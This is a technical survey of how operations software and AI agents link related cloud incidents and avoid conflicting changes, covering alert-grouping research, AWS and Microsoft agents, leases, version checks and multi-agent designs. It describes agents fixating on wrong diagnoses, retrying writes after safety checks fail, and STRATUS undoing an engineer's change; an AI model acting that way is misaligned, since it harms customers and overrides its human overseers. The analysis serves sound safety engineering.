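Chen and colleagues trained LiDAR on links that Microsoft's engineers had recorded between January 2017 and August 2018, and tested it on links from the following two months. The data covered 465 services. LiDAR's F1 score was above 0.93 for eight of ten applications, and 0.89 and 0.77 for the other two. Combining text with component information helped because each was weaker for different applications. For one application, text alone scored 0.97 and component information alone 0.73, while for another the scores were 0.68 and 0.88. LiDAR scored lower when linking a person's report to a monitor's report (0.76) than when linking two monitors' reports (0.998). The lower score is a concern for agents that start work from customers' support tickets.

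*Understanding and Handling Alert Storm for Online Service Systems* (2020), by Zhao and colleagues, describes itself as the first study of alert storms based on large-scale real data. Their method detects a storm, removes noise, and groups the remaining alerts by text and by distance between services and between servers. It then shows engineers one representative alert from each group. The method works directly on the storm and does not learn from earlier failures.

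GRLIA's designers tested it on six months of alerts from Huawei Cloud's networking service, where a failure produced roughly 200 alerts on average. Engineers labelled the related alerts by hand. GRLIA's NMI was 0.83 to 0.91 over three test months, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for a modified version of LiDAR and about 0.70 for the method of Zhao and colleagues. Because GRLIA does not train on engineers' labels, the researchers replaced LiDAR's trained text component with ready-made word vectors, which may have weakened LiDAR. After GRLIA went into use, the average time to handle a failure was 19% to 25% lower than in each of the three previous months. This result is encouraging, but it rests on 26 failures in one month, and the earlier failures may have been harder to handle.

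iPACK, a system from 2023, links customers' support tickets. Customers describe the same failure in very different ways, so iPACK first links alerts to one another and then attaches each ticket to the alerts that match it. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) reports F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Ghosh and colleagues built DiLink to improve on LiDAR, mainly for incidents in different services. Their dependency graph had 610 services and more than 5,500 connections. DiLink converts an incident's text into one list of numbers and its surroundings in the graph into another. Joining the two lists gave an F1 score of 0.80, slightly worse than text alone (0.83), because their numbers did not correspond. Rotating the text numbers to line up with the graph numbers before joining them raised the score to 0.96. The gain over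 text alone was especially large for incidents in different products, where text alone scored 0.75 and DiLink about 0.95.

DiLink's test was easier than live use because half the alert pairs in it were linked, whereas most pairs on an ordinary day are unrelated. DiLink's precision and recall imply that it wrongly links about 3.2% of unrelated pairs. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were linked, it would find about 96 of them and make about 314 wrong links, a precision of 23%. Precision would be much higher in an outage where most alerts come from one fault, but an error rate of about 3% is still enough to make chains of links join separate faults fairly often.

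Scores also fall when other researchers test a system on their own data.

| System | F1 in its own study | F1 in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.77–0.999 | 0.83 by Ghosh and colleagues; 0.57–0.66 by COLA's designers |
| iPACK | 0.87–0.94 | 0.62–0.66 by COLA's designers |
| DiLink | 0.96 | — |
| COLA | 0.90–0.93 | — |

Some of the drop has innocent explanations, since the COLA paper had to rebuild the other systems from their published descriptions and used only the part of iPACK that links alerts, without the tickets. But researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, and a method that suits one company's records may not suit another's. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a system will work at another company, which would do better to test it on its own past outages.

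### What language models add

COLA was an early attempt to use a language model to link related alerts. It accepts pairs of alerts with a positive score and sends the others to the model, along with summaries of engineers' written procedures for each type of alert. The procedures list possible causes and effects, so the model can connect a drive's low voltage to a database problem even if the two alerts have never appeared together.

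*Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* tested COLA on alerts from a large cloud company in June 2023. A model given only instructions and two examples scored between 0.65 and 0.67, about as well as the best older method. A model with additional training on the company's own labelled alerts scored between 0.90 and 0.93. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so they may score higher than 0.67 without that extra training.

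COLA's published results do not quite fit the description of its design. In the first of the three data sets, the statistical stage alone made about 32 wrong links for every 100 true pairs, while the full system made about 11. But a model that receives only the pairs the statistical stage rejected can add links, not remove them. Either the full system also re-examined accepted pairs, or the two tests differed in some other way.

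The model's instructions also don't clearly distinguish similar alerts from alerts with a shared cause. One rule allows the model to treat two alerts as related if their recommended repairs are roughly the same. Two disks can fail independently and need the same repair, so this rule could assign two unrelated faults to one agent.

COLA was also slow, taking an average of 7.4 seconds per pair on four graphics cards. At that rate, judging the 19,900 pairs among 200 alerts one after another would take about 41 hours. Faster hardware and parallel work would shorten this a great deal, and a system could reuse its answer for alerts of the same type. Even so, *AlertGuardian* uses a small graph model to filter out noise, because of the cost and delay of a language model. It uses language models for two less urgent jobs: summarising the remaining alerts and improving the rules that produce noisy ones.

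Recent research has concentrated on related tasks, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how accurately a current language model groups alerts by fault. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, still presents iPACK as the more recent advance in grouping duplicate reports. The agents in *GALA* diagnose faults by following the paths along which a fault could have spread, up to a limited depth, and ranking the likely causes. This kind of diagnosis could also reveal linked incidents, if two agents traced different alerts to the same failed component. The company would pay for two investigations, and it would have to compare their findings before either agent made a change.

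### Why major outages are the hardest case

Missing telemetry can hide the link between a fault and its effects. Suppose that service A relies on B and B relies on C. If C fails and only A and C raise alerts, the alerts may seem to come from separate faults. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why a service in the middle may not raise an alert. Its measurements may stay just below the alert threshold, or it may tolerate the fault well enough to keep working. In a major outage, telemetry may also be missing because the monitoring software depends on the service that failed.

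GRLIA fills such gaps by comparing raw measurements. If processor use on three servers rises and falls together, the servers probably have the same problem, whether or not all three raised alerts. Without this step, GRLIA's NMI fell from 0.83–0.91 to 0.78–0.85. But it can make the comparison only for past failures, because the measurements are incomplete while a failure is still developing. During an outage, it relies on what it learned from earlier failures.

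Dependency maps go out of date just as easily. Chen and colleagues describe the structure of large online services as "neither known nor fixed", since engineers constantly update the components. LiDAR therefore builds its map from past incident links, so two components have no direct connection until engineers have linked their incidents. DiLink adds connections from Microsoft's system records. Its accuracy fell when Ghosh and colleagues deleted connections at random, and with none left it did no better than using text alone.

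Mitigations can make a map outdated within minutes, for example when a drain sends traffic to a zone that wasn't handling it before. Traces, which record the path of individual requests from service to service, can provide a more current map, and *GALA* builds its graph from them. But a request that fails at the first service leaves no record of the services it would have reached next.

Alerts may also arrive in a misleading order. Many alert rules fire only after a problem has lasted for some time. If a disk monitor waits five minutes and a checkout monitor waits one, a disk fault that makes purchases fail will trigger the checkout alert four minutes before the disk alert. In the example from *Groot*, the first alert came from the checkout, although the cause was new code in another service. A method that used only the dependency graph and the alerts on each service would have pointed to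 a third service, because that service had two alerts. *Groot* instead connects individual events using rules about what can cause what.

Two alerts can still be linked correctly when their order is wrong, because the link has no direction. The order matters when an agent has to choose where to make a change. In Microsoft's records, the "parent" of a linked pair is the incident that engineers investigated first, and the arrows on COLA's map run from the service that alerted earlier to the one that alerted later. An agent that assumed the parent incident or the earlier alert was the cause might start by restarting a healthy service.

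A major outage also makes the signals used to group alerts less reliable. When hundreds of services raise alerts within the same ten minutes, timing does little to show which alerts share a cause, and an independent fault is easy to overlook. Records of which alerts occurred together in the past are of limited use if the combination of failures is new.

The studies of LiDAR, GRLIA, DiLink and COLA do not report separate accuracy figures for major outages. The closest evidence is one case from Chen and colleagues, in which a network failure made customers' virtual machines restart across a whole area. LiDAR ranked hundreds of incidents from around that time by how likely they were to be linked to the restarts, and on-call engineers confirmed that 12 of the top 16 were linked. The case does not show how many linked incidents LiDAR ranked lower.

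## Giving linked incidents to one agent

Linking two incidents does not by itself prevent conflicting changes. Even if software correctly traces failed logins and failed payments to the same database, the agents investigating the two problems can still both restart it.

Linking incidents helps only after a single agent owns the combined incident. The owner needs a message with the evidence from the other incident, since the payment errors may rule out an explanation that fits the logins. The other agents must also lose permission to make their own changes for that incident. Just telling them to stop is less reliable, because an agent in the middle of a long reasoning step may act before it reads the instruction.

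### How AWS handles a new incident

AWS DevOps Agent triages each alarm or support ticket within seconds. According to AWS, it compares the new incident with active investigations within a look-back window, typically 20 minutes, and considers the affected components, their region and the timing. It then either schedules a separate investigation (a "Proceed" decision) or attaches the incident to an existing one (a "Linked" decision). When it links an incident, it also sends the existing investigation a steering message with the new incident's details and the reasons for the link.

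A linked incident gets no investigation of its own, so no second agent starts work on it. AWS's *Task* lists the fields in the incident's record, which can hold the identifier of the main investigation and the reason for the link. AWS also sends the reason to the company's ticket system and Slack channel, where an engineer may spot a mistake. Engineers can unlink an incident, which then gets its own investigation. They can also write their own rules for the triage stage.

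The steering message may not take effect immediately. The agent queues messages that people send to a running investigation and reads them between reasoning steps, never in the middle of a tool call, according to AWS documentation quoted in *You can now add messages in chat* (Takayama, 2026). AWS does not specify whether triage messages wait in the same queue. If they do, the agent will finish any step it has begun before it learns about the linked incident.

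Amazon says triage is meant to avoid duplicate work and wasted resources, so any protection it gives against conflicting changes is indirect and comes from having fewer agents at work. If triage misses a link between incidents, several investigations of the same fault can still run at the same time. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of three concurrent investigations per Agent Space, which is the set of accounts and tools that AWS's agent can use for one team or application.

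For now, the limits on what the agent may change provide more protection than triage does. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent has been able to change infrastructure only since 25 August 2026, and this ability is off by default. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it on two staged faults. In one, the agent asked for approval and added a missing network route, and the application recovered. In the other, the agent could not carry out its plan because the feature did not support the required firewall change.

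An engineer must approve every change, and the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. It refuses to delete resources even with approval. But each approval covers a single operation, so two engineers supervising separate investigations could each approve a restart of the same database without knowing about the other's approval.

### What other products merge

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent, merges only repeated alerts from the same alert rule. According to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts*, a new alert joins any open investigation for that rule. If the earlier investigation closed within a set period, the agent reopens it. The period is three hours by default, and companies can set it from one to 24 hours. A database failure that triggers one rule for logins and another for payments would therefore start two investigations.

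Microsoft tried merging alerts on a web application in which it had caused real failures. Nine alerts from three rules led to six investigations. Four alerts about slow responses shared one investigation. Three about server errors each got their own because Microsoft had switched merging off for that rule. The last two, about high processor use, were also investigated separately because they were more than three hours apart and the rule's merging window was one hour.

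Microsoft recommends turning off merging for critical alerts, reasoning that a repeated alert probably means the first mitigation did not work. That justifies a new investigation, but an investigation that can make changes may repeat or reverse a mitigation that has not yet had time to work. Microsoft's agent can act without approval, and its default response plan allows this for alerts of the second-lowest severity.

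A configuration mistake can also cause duplicate work. Microsoft warns that if a company adds its own response plans and leaves the default one in place, the agent may process an incident twice or send it to the wrong custom agent.

Elementary's *Incident Merging* describes how users of its data-monitoring software can merge several incidents and pick one as the primary. An automatic rule can also merge incidents when at least two tables go out of date within a day because of the same source, and an AI agent can look for shared causes among open incidents. Like AWS and Microsoft, Elementary presents merging as a way to reduce noise or repeated work.

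### Where linking breaks down

A slow fault can outlast the look-back window. In the AWS outage of October 2025, about seven hours passed between the loss of DynamoDB's addresses and the detection of the health-check problem, so a 20-minute window would not have linked the two.

Shorter cascades can split too. Suppose one fault raises alerts at 12:00, 12:15 and 12:30. The 12:30 alert starts a second investigation if the window runs from the start of the first, but all three alerts stay together if it runs from the latest linked incident. AWS does not specify which applies. AWS also compares new incidents only with active investigations, so an alert may start a new investigation if the first has already finished. That could happen often, since the agent can reach a diagnosis within minutes.

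A longer window would catch more of these links, but it would also compare each incident with more unrelated ones. Suppose a company has six unrelated incidents an hour and its software wrongly links 3% of unrelated pairs. With a 20-minute window, a new incident is compared with two others on average, and the chance of a wrong link is about 6%. With a four-hour window, it is compared with 24 others on average, and the chance is about 52%.

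Two incidents can also arrive before the software has registered either. If triage takes five seconds and the login and payment alerts arrive two seconds apart, the check on the second alert may find no active investigation, so the software starts a second one. At 200 alerts a minute, about 17 would arrive in those five seconds. The DynamoDB Enactors had a similar flaw.

AWS's incident records carry a version number for optimistic locking, which rejects an update if the record has changed since the updater read it. This prevents conflicting edits to one record, but not the creation of two records for the same fault. Triage could avoid this by handling one incident at a time, but that would cause delays during an alert storm. It could also register every incident first and compare them afterwards. It would then need a fixed rule, such as making the older incident the main one, so that two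 incidents did not each link to the other.

Agents from different vendors may not share any records. If a company runs its login service on Azure and its database on AWS, each vendor's agent may open an investigation with no record of the other's. The same can happen when two teams use AWS's agent in separate Agent Spaces, because AWS isolates each space's investigation history. A broader space would let the agent link more incidents, but AWS warns that too broad a space slows the agent and adds complexity.

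Some products offer part of a shared record. Microsoft's agent marks each alert as acknowledged in Azure Monitor to show other tools that it is being handled, which helps if the other agent checks that status and is responding to the same alert. Dynatrace's *Orchestrate multicloud AI agents for autonomous incident resolution* describes an app that groups related symptoms into one problem and can send it to agents from AWS, Microsoft and Google in parallel. The app shows their findings in one view and keeps an audit trail, but Dynatrace describes no rule that stops the agents from making conflicting changes. A company using the app would still have to name one agent as the owner and give the others read-only access. It could automate part of this by having its own software withdraw other agents' permissions when an AWS status event shows that the AWS agent has linked an incident.

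Linked incidents are hardest to handle when the link is discovered after both agents have acted. Suppose the login agent has rolled back the database software and the payment agent has raised the connection limit. Whether the database then recovers or gets worse, merging the two incident records does not show which change caused it.

Before handing over the incident, the company should block the agent that is giving up control. Otherwise, that agent may make another change while the new owner is reading about the earlier ones. The new owner then needs a list of every change the other agent made or started, with times. It should also read the current state of the database again.

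AWS documents automatic linking only for new incidents. If two investigations are already running, an engineer could cancel one and send its findings to the other. AWS has supported messages to running investigations since 31 August 2026. It does not accept messages to investigations that have failed or timed out, so an engineer has to start a new one. Any incidents linked to the old investigation would have to move to the new one, or no agent would be working on them.

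### Wrong merges and missed links

Although a missed link can let two agents act on the same fault, merging unrelated incidents can also delay a repair, because the agent assigned to them may look for only one cause. Suppose a full disk interrupts payments at 10:00, an expired certificate stops logins at 10:05, and triage merges the two incidents. The agent clears the disk by 10:40 and only then notices that logins are still failing. A separate agent could have started on the certificate 35 minutes earlier. A simple precaution is to keep the incident open until every linked alert has cleared and to unlink any alert that is still active after the repair.

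Research on diagnosis by language models offers little evidence of how they cope when unrelated incidents are wrongly merged. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open-source models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, but each scenario contained alerts from a single fault, so the models never had to work out that the alerts had two causes.

AWS says that linking "isn't a one-way door" because an operator can unlink incidents. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), by a former head of incident management at Slack, warns that merging is hard to undo. Unlinking a record takes moments, but it does not recover lost time or reverse changes that an agent made on a false assumption. *Area Command* advises against merging in a hurry because simultaneous incidents are common, while related ones are much less common. At Slack, half a dozen open incidents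 were normal on a weekday.

How sure triage should be before it links two incidents depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that they share a fault, W the cost of a wrong merge and M the cost of a missed link, linking has the lower expected cost when

p > W / (W + M).

Suppose that a wrong merge prolongs the outage by 30 minutes. If agents can only investigate, a missed link mostly wastes computing time, which a company might consider as bad as one minute of outage. Triage should then link incidents only when the link is at least 97% likely to be correct. If the agents can make changes and a missed link would prolong the outage by 60 minutes, the threshold falls to 33%. A company that lets its agents change infrastructure should therefore reconsider the rules it wrote for read-only agents. These figures are invented, and real ones vary with the incident.

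Unrelated incidents should stay separate even when they get in each other's way. At Slack, several teams sometimes needed exclusive use of the same deployment system for risky repairs. Great Circle describes how Slack kept the incidents separate and appointed a coordinator above them, who decided which repair went first but did not manage any incident. Slack needed a coordinator about twice a year, usually for about an hour. Operations agents might need one more often, because they can start repairs faster than people can.

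### Why one agent may not be enough

Putting one agent in charge creates a different risk. In Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, Lorin Hochstein argues that a single agent can fixate on a wrong explanation and keep pursuing it without making progress. People do this too, which is one reason companies assign several engineers to a serious incident. Hochstein has seen AI coding tools persist with an unproductive approach until a human redirected them. He expects later models to fixate less but doubts that any individual agent will avoid it completely. Since a company has to recover from every incident, including the few that a single agent can't resolve, he concludes that it will eventually need a team of agents, people or both.

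Hochstein offers no measurements, but other work makes the risk plausible. Riddell and colleagues catalogued 16 common reasoning failures in their tests, some of which helped to predict whether a model's diagnosis was correct. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly identified that file uploads were failing but blamed an unspecified "backend service, API, or database" when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. The answer still scored well on automatic measures that reward shared wording, so automatic scoring can miss a wrong diagnosis, as a tired engineer can.

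AWS has its agent test several explanations within one investigation, which should make it less likely to fixate on one. In AWS's example, a shop's checkout slows down and the agent considers three possible causes: a recent configuration change, a slow payment provider and a shortage of database connections. It rules out the configuration change because it only affected logging, and the payment provider because it slowed down after the checkout did. AWS gives no figures for how often this approach works, and an agent cannot test an explanation it never thinks of. In May 2026, AWS added a check that detects when the agent repeats the same tool call and makes it try something else. This breaks the simplest kind of loop, but an agent can still pursue a wrong idea through many different tool calls.

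Adding agents helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. If each of two agents is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If they use the same model, read the same data and always fail together, both are wrong 10% of the time. Hochstein points to a software engineering technique in which each reviewer reads a document from an assigned perspective, such as that of a user, designer or tester. Operations agents could divide an incident similarly, with one looking at recent changes, another at the network and a third at the database.

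Agents working on an incident as a team have to maintain what Hochstein calls common ground, a shared and current understanding of the incident. Everyone involved needs to know whether the harm is growing, which explanations haven't been ruled out, who is investigating them and what changes others have made. An AI system can summarise this on request, but an agent that doesn't know its information is out of date has no reason to ask. When Hochstein wrote, he knew of no product that did this coordination unprompted.

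### Many investigators, one agent that makes changes

To guard against fixation, a company can let many agents read telemetry and propose mitigations while giving only one permission to carry them out. Google's AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel before it selects a mitigation.

In the database example, the login agent might propose a restart and the payment agent a higher connection limit. Each would send the owner its proposal, its evidence and the time it read each value. The owner would compare the proposals, check the values again, make one change and tell the others what it had done. Each investigator could then check whether the change had helped with the symptoms it was investigating. Great Circle recommends a similar role, the incident tech lead, for the most complex incidents that people handle. The tech lead must combine what the specialists report and look for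 contradictions, but need not know any one component best. For example, if a suspected fault in one component should cause errors in another and there are none, the explanation is probably wrong.

An owner that has fixated on one explanation could still ignore good evidence, so someone else must be able to take the incident away from it. A company might require the owner to answer each objection before making a change, and refer the incident to an engineer if symptoms have not improved within a set time. Since 2 October 2026, AWS has let engineers fork an investigation from any message in its timeline to explore a different explanation without altering the original investigation.

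The arrangement also slows some work. Engineers sometimes change a system just to test an explanation, such as by switching off a feature to see whether the errors stop. Investigators without write access would have to ask the owner to run these tests, and the owner may have to run them one at a time so that their effects don't mix. If two separate faults were wrongly merged into one incident, the owner may also have to repair them one at a time.

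Giving linked incidents to one agent works only if triage finds the link. If triage treats the login and payment problems as separate, each will have its own owner, and both owners will be able to restart the database. Making one agent responsible for all changes to the database, whichever incident they belong to, reduces this risk. That agent would receive both restart requests even if triage had missed the link, and could see that one restart was enough. It would still need the locks described in the next section to exclude changes by engineers and conventional automation.

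## Locks, validation and repair when agents act at the same time

A lease is the usual way to keep other agents from changing a database that one agent owns. Leases expire because an agent that crashed while holding a permanent lock would block every later repair. But a slow agent can lose its lease without noticing and then make its change anyway.

### When a lease expires before its holder writes

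A lease does not prevent the outdated rollback in the earlier stale-read example. Suppose a login agent takes a two-minute lease on a database, but its overloaded language model takes three minutes to decide on a rollback. Meanwhile, the lease expires, and a payment agent takes a new lease and installs a repaired version. The login agent's rollback then removes the repair, even though the two agents never held the lease at the same time.

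Kleppmann (2016) described the same failure in ordinary programs, which can stop for several minutes while they free memory. The database HBase used to have this bug. Checking the lease just before writing does not fix it, because the program can stop between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub where the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

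His remedy is for the lock service to issue a higher number each time it grants the lease. The login agent might receive number 33 and the payment agent number 34. Each agent sends its number with every write, and the database stores the highest number it has received. Once the payment agent has written with number 34, the database rejects any later write marked 33. The source code of etcd, which can serve as a lock service, includes two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease problem and this solution.

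The login agent's late write may still arrive after the payment agent has read the database but before it has written anything. The database has not yet received number 34, so it accepts the write, leaving the payment agent with stale data. The payment agent can prevent this by registering its number with the database as soon as it gets the lease, before it reads anything.

Kleppmann separates locks that save work from locks that prevent damage, and only the second kind needs this protection. If a lease only keeps two agents from investigating the same alert, an occasional failure wastes some computing time. But a database has to check the numbers when the lease is meant to keep two agents from changing it at the same time.

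A longer lease makes accidental expiry rarer, but if the holder crashes, nobody else can repair the resource until the lease runs out. The software around the model could instead keep renewing a short lease while the model reasons. But renewal shows only that this software is still running, so a company would also need to limit how long one agent can hold a lease in total.

### Checking that the data is still current

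A lease number shows that the writer holds the newest lease, but not that its information is current. Judging from the published accounts, a lease number alone would not have stopped the slow Enactor in the AWS race, because that Enactor got its lock last and would have had the highest number. To catch outdated information, the record itself needs a version number that changes with every update. The agent's software notes the version when the agent reads the record, and the database accepts a write only if the version is still the same. DynamoDB supports these conditional writes, and so does Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines.

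A version check can block an agent unnecessarily, because it also stops the agent when the change doesn't affect whether its action is safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to put a saved copy of some data into use. The copy is at version 17 and has passed its quality checks. Either an auditor's note or a failed quality check would raise it to version 18, but only the failed check would make the agent's action unsafe.

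The tests covered sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job, rolling back a bad release and revoking access. In most trials, a second writer changed the data just before the agent's write took effect. The middle column of the table counts only trials in which that change was harmless.

| What the database checks as it writes | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the agent | Actions completed safely |
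|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% depends on the design of the test, since it is the share of harmless changes that touched the same record. A company whose records rarely change would see far fewer blocked actions. But in a busier test, where 70% of the random changes were harmless, agents safely completed only 33.5% of their actions with the version check, compared with 77.8% with the check on specific facts. Those agents waited 0.3 seconds before writing, and an agent that reasons for minutes would run into many more changes.

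Checking specific facts works only if someone has listed the right ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that were not on their list, such as an expired approval, and this check detected none of them. The version check caught the three that changed the same record, but not the two that changed other tables. One of those two was a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. Making the deletion conditional on there being no references still failed when the two operations overlapped. It worked once both writers had to lock the file's record before they checked or added references.

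The version number should also come from the software that handled the read, not from the model. When the models wrote the expected version into their own requests, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version. Models that reliably copied the number caused unsafe writes in at most 1.1% of decisions. These were small models that run on a single computer, but there is no reason to depend on any model for a number that ordinary software can record.

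An agent still has to decide what to do after the database refuses its write. Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which no retry was safe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. Giving them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Telling them that a safety condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The database would have blocked the retries too, so a more informative message mainly saves time.

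### Two-phase locking and optimistic validation

A version check protects a single write, but an agent handling an incident may read dozens of values and make several changes, all of which must be consistent with what other agents are doing. Databases have two standard ways of making such work serializable.

Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and it holds them all until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same item, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock of either kind. The result is always serializable, but agents can block each other indefinitely. If two agents read a database's connection limit and both then try to raise it, neither can get an exclusive lock while the other holds its shared one. The software has to break this deadlock by stopping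 one agent, reversing its changes and restarting it.

Optimistic validation uses no locks while the agents work. The software records what each agent reads and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the software checks whether any value the agent read has since changed. If none has, it applies all the agent's changes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts over.

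Validation can miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes a test in which one agent wrote a support ticket and revised it, while a second agent read the first version and passed it on. The second agent changed nothing, so the software never validated its read. The same could happen when many agents investigate an incident but only one may make changes, unless that agent rereads the values the others give it.

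### Why both methods are expensive for agents

Lyu and colleagues argue that methods that work well for databases suit agents poorly because agents run for minutes, read a wide range of data, and change live systems that nobody can copy.

A database transaction usually holds its locks for milliseconds. If each agent holds its locks for four minutes, the second agent in the queue waits four minutes and the third waits eight. Queues are more common when agents read many resources. An agent that lists every program in a cluster takes a shared lock on all of them, and nobody else can change any of them until the agent is done.

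Locks do little to prevent conflicts if agents release them between steps. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) gave four agents conflicting instructions for the same online orders, some to cancel an order and others to change its address. With a lock around each tool call, the agents made 4.91 conflicting changes per run, compared with 4.97 without locks, because each agent released its lock while it planned and the others made changes during that time. Holding a lock for the whole task removed the conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. The waits averaged only about 0.1 seconds because the simulated planning was short. When a real language model did the planning, the lock blocked every other agent for the whole model call, about 0.7 seconds.

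With validation, agents repeat work instead of waiting. By the earlier rough estimate, there is a 74% chance that at least one of twenty values is outdated after four minutes. If validation rejected an agent's changes whenever a value was outdated, and the odds stayed the same, the agent would need 1/(1 − 0.74), or almost four, attempts on average, and a four-minute task would take about 15 minutes. In the Atomix test with a real model, validation rejected three changes per run when four agents competed and seven when eight competed, so in effect one agent succeeded at a time.

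Validation also needs a record of what each agent has read, which is hard to get. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built software that reconstructs this record from agents' requests for data. Within a single step, it captured only 26.1% of the items the agents used, since an agent can also rely on something it read earlier. Keeping the log for a whole session helped, but Khan estimates that it still covered less than 70% of the reads that influenced the agents.

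For the reads it could detect, S-Bus worked as intended. Khan tested it alongside two databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, with many agents competing for the same data. The three systems together rejected about 427,000 of 473,000 attempted changes, and no agent silently overwrote another's work. This is evidence that validation is safe, but with 90% of changes rejected, agents would lose a lot of time if each rejection meant several more minutes of reasoning. Preventing overwrites did not ensure a sensible result, either. When several agents wrote to the same text, S-Bus kept every contribution and 100% of the results contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% when agents overwrote one another.

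The third difficulty is specific to live systems. An agent cannot keep a restart in a private buffer until its task is finished, because it has to see whether the restart helped before choosing the next step. Locking has a similar problem when it breaks a deadlock, because the changes it must reverse have already affected customers.

The older methods are still useful despite these drawbacks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locking wherever repeating a model's work would be worse than making other agents wait. In Atomix's own stress test, which combined competing agents with occasional tool failures, locking produced clean results in 81% of runs, validation in 82% and Atomix in 84%. If a company's agents rarely touch the same resource, a simple lock with a time limit may be enough.

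### STRATUS allows one writer and undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of operations agents that avoids conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time. The agents that detect and diagnose the failure have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes the changes, and an undo agent reverses them if they fail.

Before each attempt, the mitigation agent records the state of the system and its severity:

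severity = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service commitments) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. The agent then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay, and otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a drain and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a faulty version raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

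The system should therefore never be worse off after an attempt than at the start of the incident. The guarantee covers only the state after an attempt, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 during the attempt. The guarantee also requires every change to be reversible. STRATUS either rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

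Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents repair staged faults in small cloud applications. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems, while the next best agent solved 6. STRATUS was also slower, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with the other agent's 223. It solved only 2 problems when it had a single attempt, and 3 when it could try again but not undo its failed attempts. The sample is small, but the increase from 3 to 9 when STRATUS could undo failed attempts suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix.

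On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This result is less convincing because in eight of the problems the staged fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs. The paper acknowledges that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

According to its paper, STRATUS also has no concurrency control beyond its own lock and assumes that no other agent is making changes at the same time. Engineers and conventional automation do not take that lock. Suppose STRATUS raises a service from 10 servers to 12, an engineer raises it to 20, and an unrelated alert then increases the severity. STRATUS may respond by restoring the original 10 servers, which removes the engineer's change along with its own.

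### CoAgent tells agents what has changed

CoAgent (Lyu et al., 2026) is a layer of software between the agents and the system they operate that lets several agents make changes at once. It relies on the fact that a language model, unlike a database transaction, can judge whether a change affects its plan and then repair only the affected part. Every tool call passes through CoAgent, and every tool declares which objects it reads and which it changes.

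CoAgent gives each agent a place in a fixed order at the start. The agents still work at the same time, but the final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order. Without an order, agents could keep reacting to messages about each other's changes forever. Suppose that checkout and payments each have 16 servers. One agent must give checkout half as many servers as payments, and another must give payments half as many as checkout. Both act at once, leaving 8 and 8. Each then learns of the other's change and corrects its own number, giving 4 and 4, then 2 and 2, and so on. If the checkout agent comes first in the order, it sets checkout to 8 and never has to react to the payments agent. The payments agent learns about the 8, sets payments to 4, and stops.

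To maintain the order, CoAgent filters what agents read. An agent sees changes by agents before it in the order but not by agents after it, even if they have already acted. For files and settings, CoAgent can keep old copies and show each agent the right one. For something like a list of running programs, it can save the result of the query after each change. But some queries have to run on the live system. CoAgent then undoes the later agents' changes, runs the query and informs those agents, which decide whether to make their changes again. During an outage, this could mean undoing a working mitigation so that another agent can query the database.

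If an agent reads a value and an agent earlier in the order then changes it, filtering cannot help. CoAgent instead sends the new value to the agent that read the old one, before that agent's next action. The agent can then keep, change or withdraw its plan. Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, so two agents cannot keep causing each other to revise their plans.

Changes take effect immediately, so they can happen in the wrong order. Suppose a service has 6 servers. The first agent in the intended order sets the number to 10 and the second adds 5, which gives 15. If the second agent acts first, the service has 11 servers when the first agent's change arrives. CoAgent takes away the 5, sets the number to 10 and adds the 5 again. If the second agent had instead set the number to 12, CoAgent would record the first agent's late change without applying it, because 12 would have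 replaced it anyway.

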